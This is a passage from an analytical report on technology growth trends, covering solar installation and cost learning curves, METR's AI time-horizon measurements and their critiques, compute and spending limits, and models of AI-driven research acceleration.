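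The cost of complete solar installations has fallen even faster. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), including a world total of 2,393 GW of solar capacity in 2025. Capacity was about 40 GW in 2010, so it doubled nearly six times. A learning curve of 20% to 25% per doubling would have reduced costs by 73% to 82%, but the actual fall of 88% works out to about 30% per doubling. Some of the difference may be temporary, because a price war has left many leading Chinese panel makers unprofitable, according to *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity* (PV Tech, 2026).

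A learning curve ties cost to production, so costs fall at a steady yearly rate only while production grows exponentially. Total solar capacity doubled about every two and a half years between 2010 and 2025. It has now passed 3,000 GW, by the higher count in SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026). If the world installed 600 GW every year, the next doubling would take five years and the one after that ten, ignoring panels that wear out. Costs could then fall much more slowly each year while still following the learning curve exactly.

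The curve also doesn't show what causes what. Making more panels can lower their cost by giving manufacturers experience and letting them build larger factories, but panels that become cheaper for some other reason also sell in greater numbers. A government that subsidises panels to bring down their cost is relying on the first effect.

### Solar installations in 2025 and 2026

Solar installations reached a record in 2025, though counts differ. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, gives 664 GW, while IEA-PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) gives 696 GW, with 410 GW in large plants and 286 GW on rooftops and other small sites. Part of the gap is because IEA-PVPS estimates more installations in China and Pakistan than official figures show.

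Yearly solar installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). These rates differ from the constant yearly growth described by Astral Codex Ten, which uses the IEA scenarios as an example of predicting a plateau too early. For 2026, SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8% to 612 GW, the first fall in more than twenty years. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 584 GW, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). In early 2025, BloombergNEF had expected 753 GW for 2026, so forecasts of solar power can be too high as well as too low.

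China accounts for most of the fall. Developers there rushed to finish projects before June 2025, when the country stopped guaranteeing new solar plants a fixed price and made them sell at market prices. SolarPower Europe expects Chinese installations to drop by 24% in 2026, while those in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region rise by 18% and those in the Middle East and Africa by 48%. It expects global installations to grow again in 2027. BloombergNEF is less optimistic. According to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025), it described the industry as entering a "low-growth phase" and blamed saturated markets as well as policy.

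Saturation would be harder to reverse than a change in pricing rules. Solar plants in one region all produce most of their power around midday, so each new plant adds electricity when it is already plentiful. IRENA's director-general, Francesco La Camera, blamed the expected fall in renewable installations mainly on grids that cannot carry the extra power. Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time in 5 years* (2026) reports that China turned away enough clean electricity in the first half of 2026 to supply Mexico for a year. Batteries and new power lines could solve this problem, but cheaper panels alone won't.

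In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). That is an average of 600 GW a year, slightly below the 2025 level. The IEA's earlier scenarios suggest that this may be too low. But growth had already slowed for two years before the fall in 2026, and it had not slowed like that when the IEA drew its flat lines in 2015 and 2018. The war with Iran could also push installations up, since it has made countries more eager to replace imported fuel (Solarserver, *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt*, 2026).

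### Why these trends lasted

Both industries repeatedly found new methods as old ones reached their limits. In 2007 Intel switched to a different material for the insulating layer inside its transistors, because the existing layer had become too thin to stop current leaking. In 2012 it began selling chips whose transistors stood up from the surface as fins, which reduced leakage further. Manufacturers have since wrapped the control electrode all the way around the channel that carries the current. Solar manufacturers learned to saw silicon into thinner slices with less waste, and redesigned the cell several times to capture more light.

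Customers also paid for each improvement. A chip with twice as many transistors was useful as soon as it went on sale, and the revenue helped pay for the next factory. Solar panels sold first to satellite builders, who would pay almost any price, then to owners of remote equipment and, with subsidies, to households in Japan and Germany. By the time subsidies shrank, panels were cheap enough to compete with other sources of power in many countries. Mars missions and supersonic airliners, by contrast, needed enormous spending up front and had few possible buyers.

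Moore's law also helped companies coordinate. The Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History* calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers treated the predicted doubling as a target. Equipment makers could develop a machine years in advance, expecting chip makers to need it on a certain date. But companies can only meet a shared target if the improvement is possible and they can afford it. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate from 2004 that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. About 25 companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do.

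## Measured progress in AI since 2019

The length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster from 2024. A broader index of AI test scores also began to rise faster in 2024, and has grown at a fairly steady rate since. Neither record shows that the growth rate is still rising. It is also unclear how well either measure reflects what AI can do in ordinary work.

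### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025. An ordinary test score stops at 100%, so it cannot keep growing exponentially. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, instead measured AI by the length of task it can complete, which has no upper limit. METR's procedure has four steps:

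1. It assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs each AI system on each task, usually six times.
4. For each system, it fits a curve relating the probability of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

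The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is always shorter. If β were 0.6, for example, it would be about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster. The system's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed were new to each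 task, so METR compares their times with those of a new hire or freelancer, who would need longer than someone familiar with the project.

### The series since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. The table gives some of the results. OpenAI makes the GPT systems and o3, and Anthropic makes the Claude systems.

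| Released | System | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4, updated | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | 3–10 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set.

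The limit exists because METR can find the task length at which a system's success drops to 50% only if the system fails some tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on just five of those. As the strongest systems fail fewer tasks, choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. If GPT-4's estimate stayed the same and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by the full 20%, the average doubling time between them would lengthen by only about 5%.

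The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in them. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, which moves the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A bias that grew with task length could change the slope, for example if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger programmers. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

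The slope also depends on the starting date and the task set:

| Data from | Doubling time, old task set | Doubling time, new task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure uses the old estimates for systems released before 2023, which METR did not retest. For the later periods, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The change lowered GPT-4's estimate by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

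METR published a further update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed publicly available systems on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

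### One step up or continuing acceleration?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each system together, so it can compare systems that took different tests. The units are arbitrary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points in September 2026, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

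Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. The top score rose by roughly 8 points a year before then and by about 15 points a year afterward. A later estimate gives 14 points a year since late 2024, so the faster rate has been roughly steady.

Time horizons can grow exponentially even when scores rise by a steady number of points. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that each five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubled every seven and a half months before April 2024 and about every four months afterwards, which is close to METR's figures. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because the rule comes from systems in METR's data.

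| Measure | Growth | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, from 2019 | Doubled every 7 months | Approximately exponential |
| METR's 50% horizon, from 2024 | Doubled every 3 months | Faster, but possibly only one step up |
| Top ECI score | About 8 points a year, then 14 to 15 | One step up in April 2024 |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | A later step up at one company |

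A single increase in the growth rate would produce the same pattern of falling doubling times that METR found, so the pattern is not enough to show continuing acceleration. Suppose the growth rate doubled once, at the start of 2024. An average from 2019 would combine five slow years with two fast ones, an average from 2023 would include only one slow year, and an average from 2024 would include none. Each later starting date would therefore give a shorter doubling time.

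The individual estimates don't show a steady acceleration either. The horizon barely grew between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then rose 12-fold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about fivefold in the nine months after that. The jump to 12 hours in early 2026 was even faster. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell whether the growth rate was rising, falling or constant over such short periods.

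Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally and found it on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. AI is easy to train in both fields because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. It cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

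METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence for a second increase. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted research.

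The case for acceleration has several limitations. METR's own list, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), includes that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. The case also relies on unreleased systems, and according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the record for public systems alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. Outsiders can't settle whether progress has accelerated because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

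OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a much smaller difference. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year for Epoch AI's version since late 2024. If the whole field had sped up as much as Anthropic, the growth rate would have risen twice in two years, which would be much stronger evidence of superexponential growth.

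### The sigmoid that levelled off too early

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth might already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's old estimates for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found its inflection point at 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, but placed the inflection point far in the future.

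The result depends heavily on how the fit measures error. If h is a system's measured horizon and ĥ is the value on the curve, METR's exponential fit minimises the sum of (ln h − ln ĥ)², while the sigmoid fit minimises the sum of (h − ĥ)². If a curve is 20% too low for both GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes on the old task set, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, it misses the first by 1.1 minutes and the second by 34.6. The sigmoid fit squares these errors, so the newer system's counts about a thousand times as much, while METR's fit counts the two equally because it uses logarithms.

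When the curve is fitted to horizons in minutes, the few most recent systems almost entirely determine its shape. Their horizons are also the least certain in minutes, with a confidence interval of 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Minutes are a reasonable choice for predicting the newest horizons closely. But logarithms make more sense for testing whether each doubling takes the same time, because they give every doubling equal weight.

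The sigmoid typically missed the data by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid because it has an extra adjustable constant and because Ge and colleagues fitted only the sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes. They acknowledge that such comparisons are not fair.

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The old estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at its inflection point in June, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This exceeded the ceiling, though the confidence interval started at 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about three and a half times the ceiling.

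The second model explains why growth might level off. It treats progress as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning. A base model learns mainly by predicting text, and reasoning training then teaches it to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first system in the data with such training. The model is

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

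where d is the release date, b and r are sigmoids for base models and reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For systems without reasoning, r is zero. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

Ge and colleagues also proved a simplified result: the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first. Its growth rate then falls as one technology after another levels off, and growth ends once the last has done so. On this view, METR's trend can continue only if there are further breakthroughs, much as Stine's curve of vehicle speeds depended on new kinds of vehicle.

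The two-part model stays close to METR's old exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes would give about six and a half hours by that date, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours five months earlier. In the model, reasoning is at half its ceiling in June 2026, so if base models had nearly levelled off by then, the combined curve could at most roughly double, to about 12 hours. Mythos Preview's time horizon is at least 16 hours, which is above that limit.

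The later results come from METR's new task set, so the comparison isn't exact. But switching task sets raised Claude Opus 4.5's estimate by only 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, far too little to explain the difference. METR's old exponential was also too low. From the same starting point, it would have reached only about four hours in February 2026.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. The ceilings they estimated were wrong, but they did show that curves predicting very different outcomes can fit the same 15 data points. METR rejects sigmoid fits because the ceiling is so hard to estimate from early data.

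### Whether every doubling is an equal step

On METR's chart, the step from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two steps represent equal improvements in AI only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together.

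One variant of METR's formula replaces log₂ t with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), fitted to the data. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly with log₂ t elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on those, to check that they had not fitted noise. Their two models were more accurate than the METR method they used for comparison on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

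Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential pattern. METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates horizons, so its method doesn't build in a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published horizons. METR's simpler formula seems to average out the flat stretch. Its chart may therefore be a good record of AI's ability on these tasks, even though its figures in minutes for the GPT-4 generation are less reliable.

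The result matters more for forecasts, because the longest existing tasks take a person about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for longer tasks. If difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a week and tasks that take a month, a small improvement in AI would produce a huge jump in the time horizon. If it rises steeply, the horizon could stall even while AI improved as fast as before. Anyone who extends METR's line to tasks that take months is assuming that neither will happen.

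### What a time horizon means in practice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares question the use of such trend lines in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that extending a long-steady line by a year or two often works, but people usually want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a certain height, and they can't read that from the line. For example, researchers can forecast perplexity, a measure of how well a system predicts text, but no one could have worked out in advance which perplexity would correspond to which level of skill at chess, and no one knows at what score an AI system would be capable of killing everyone.

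This is an objection to the measurement assumption, and it gives no reason to expect slow progress. A dangerous ability could appear at a lower score than people expect, or at a higher one. Time horizons are easier to interpret than perplexity because they refer to human work. Even so, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced them, said it was unclear how rapid gains in capability corresponded to real-world effects.

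A later METR study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), examined areas beyond software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Many showed similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely. In video understanding, the time a task took humans was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed, and Nguyen and Fithian cite another study that found the same across a broad range of paid work. In such fields, a time horizon is of little use for predicting which tasks AI can do.

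Work that requires judgment is a particular weakness. In METR's November 2026 update, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. Epoch AI tried six systems on its own staff's work, including the two that led its index. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

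OpenAI's records show a similar gap, along with rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October success rates are below 50% even for tasks of two to four hours, although months earlier METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. Success also varied by the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring the training of AI systems but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs them.

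Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of real tasks only if they take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR timed newcomers, who work more slowly than experts who know a project. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

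A constant gap would delay practical effects without slowing their growth. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that METR's chart overstates the growth rate as well as the level. OpenAI's data can't yet settle this because they cover less than a year. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If the researchers began to delegate harder work, success rates would understate the improvement.

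## What drives AI progress and how long it can continue

AI systems improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power and find methods that use it better. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because companies spent more. Their spending can't keep growing at its recent rate far into the 2030s, but progress would continue even if it slowed, because methods would still improve. AI also does a growing part of the research that improves AI, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether this feedback can keep progress accelerating.

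### Growth and limits of each input

Most figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The figures on staff and algorithmic efficiency come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which collects other researchers' estimates. The electricity figure comes from the International Energy Agency.

| Input | Growth per year | Uncertainty | Nearest known limit |
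|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5-fold since 2020 | 4- to 6-fold | Useful length of a run, around 2027 |
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024 | About 6-fold in 2023 | Money for chips and factories |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold since 2023 | Rises in spurts | Pace of new chip generations |
| Electricity used by data centres | About 12%, 2019–2024 | Includes data centres that don't run AI | Local grid connections |
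| Training data | No good recent estimate | – | Public human-written text, 2026–2032 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold, 2023–2025 | Includes staff who do no research | Supply of skilled people |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3-fold | 1.5- to 10-fold | Unknown |

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of ability requires. If it triples, a company can train an equally able system with a third of the compute. The compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

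The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year. Together, these would increase training compute 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the observed rate. Higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold.

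Part of the extra money has paid for longer training runs, whose length has grown 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, since a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies added chips faster.

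Leading AI companies' compute has grown faster than the world's total supply because they have taken a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects that this will stop being possible within a few years. If their share and the length of their training runs then stayed constant, training compute would grow more slowly, no faster than the supply of chips. At the current growth in chip sales, that would eventually be 2.5-fold a year. Companies could delay the slowdown by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final runs in 2024, so this could increase the compute for final runs at most tenfold, and only once. The full increase would leave no compute for experiments.

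Construction plans also suggest slower growth. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much compute as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so compute at the largest single site would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Companies can train one system across several sites, but this is harder than using one site.

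### Electricity, data and the limits to 2030

The largest data centres need nearly a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes, and companies can build such a site in about two years. Most of the capacity for 2028 therefore has to be under way already. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030, which would still be less than 3% of world consumption. Connecting a gigawatt to one local grid is a more immediate problem than generating enough electricity worldwide. The agency's projection could be too low, because it predates the spending plans of 2026 and the agency's scenarios for solar power were repeatedly too low.

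Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. They can partly replace it with AI-generated text and with tasks that a program can score. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most gains in algorithmic efficiency really come from better data. If he is right, some gains won't recur, because a company can remove the bad text from its training data only once. But it can keep creating new practice tasks, and AI can help.

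In 2024, Epoch AI examined power, chips, data and communication delays between chips, and estimated that the largest feasible training run by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, with power as the tightest constraint. That is 400 times larger than the largest run in its records, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030, but at fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach Epoch AI's estimated limit by early 2029. They would reach it in late 2029 at fourfold growth and in late 2028 at sixfold growth. The starting point for these projections is uncertain because companies have disclosed little about training compute since 2024.

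### How long spending can grow

When they reported their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Not all of this is for AI. The table shows what their spending would be if it kept growing at that rate, compared with current US output of roughly $31 trillion a year.

| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Share of current US output |
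|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 13% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 23% |

If spending kept growing by 77% a year, doubling every 15 months, four companies would be spending more by 2033 than the whole country now produces. World output may be a fairer comparison, since the companies earn money worldwide. It is currently somewhat under $120 trillion, and their spending would pass that level in 2035.

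Output will grow too, normally by about 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. To keep the companies' spending in 2030 at 7% of US output, the economy would have to triple in four years. Spending growth must therefore slow within a few years unless AI raises output far faster than any earlier technology has. We can't tell from this exactly when it will slow, and spending could rise to 4% or even 7% of output if investors expect large enough profits.

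Those expectations matter because AI companies pay for much of their growth with outside investment. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd noted that revenue growth seemed to be speeding up. But Todd attributed this to Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, and said Anthropic's growth might slow to the industry's rate once it had caught up.

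### Why slower growth in compute need not stop progress

Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, the amount a company would have needed to get the same result with its old methods. When training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If budgets stopped growing but chips and methods kept improving as before, it would still grow about 4.5-fold a year.

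Cunningham and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 15 points on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of test scores. By this relationship, 15-fold annual growth in effective compute would add about 18 points a year, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI observes. Annual growth of 4.5-fold would add about 10. Progress would then be a little over half as fast as before, and forecasters could easily mistake this slowdown for the start of a plateau.

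The calculation assumes that methods improve as quickly without growth in compute. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues casts doubt on this. They found that algorithmic efficiency had grown 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones, so some new methods pay off only when a company also uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

C = min(A, T) × T

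where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until compute catches up. The true relationship is probably less strict, and researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because that is what they were looking for.

### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises his argument, which starts from a change in how companies improve AI. Until 2024, most gains came from pre-training base models on text. Since then, companies have relied more on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a good score.

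Ord calculates that reinforcement learning (RL) produces much less improvement per unit of compute than pre-training does. The compute used for RL grew quickly at first because it was a small part of the total. If pre-training uses 10 units of compute and RL uses 1, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 11 to 20, which is less than double. The next tenfold increase raises it to 110, more than five times as much. Ord thought RL had room for roughly two tenfold increases, one that would add little to total compute and one that would add a lot. RL also works best on tasks whose answers a program can check.

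Ord also attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to letting models use more compute each time they answer. A company pays for training once but pays for this extra compute with every use, and the cost of running AI on longer tasks may be rising faster than the length of the tasks. METR gives little weight to cost when it measures time horizons, so they could keep rising for a while even if Ord is right.

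His date is close to the year when training runs may stop getting longer. However, according to thezvi, METR found no significant bottleneck that would hold up Anthropic in the 12 months from November 2026. METR had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it saw more data. Ord's argument is also weaker if AI is finding better training methods, because he bases it on how efficiently companies have used compute so far.

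### When feedback makes acceleration self-sustaining

In the chip industry, each doubling took more research than the last. If AI research also gets harder, progress slows unless research effort grows. AI could supply the extra effort itself, because better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. A simple version of their model is

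g = R^λ / A^β

where A is algorithmic efficiency, g is its growth rate, R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. With constant effort, g falls as A rises. Now suppose that a 1% increase in A improves AI enough to raise research effort by s%. The growth rate then changes by about λs − β percent, so it rises only if

(λ/β) × s > 1

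The ratio λ/β is the return to research. Full automation doesn't guarantee that the product exceeds 1, because research might get harder more quickly than AI improves. The product can also exceed 1 for a while and then drop to 1 or below.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed progress up a great deal. If outside inputs grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of A eventually settles at 1/(1 − (λ/β)s) times what it would be without feedback. When (λ/β)s is 0.5, progress in algorithms becomes twice as fast and stays at that rate, so a company that doubles its pace may not have crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar condition, adds that AI research could cross the threshold before any acceleration becomes visible. When companies share or copy improvements, the field could cross it even if no single company would on its own.

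### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs had each roughly tripled every year, so the return was about 1. From the relationship between compute and ECI scores, they calculated that acceleration would be self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%.

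They then made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI benefited engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' figure very likely too high, and research speeds up less than engineers do because it also needs compute. They concluded that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough but appeared to be strengthening.

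This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. The next table shows the threshold for other estimates they list, assuming that research inputs still triple each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

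The feedback could also weaken as AI uses up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the rest. METR tested this with a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. The Decoder reports that six AI systems contributed little when they started from an already fast version with up to $10,000 to spend. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

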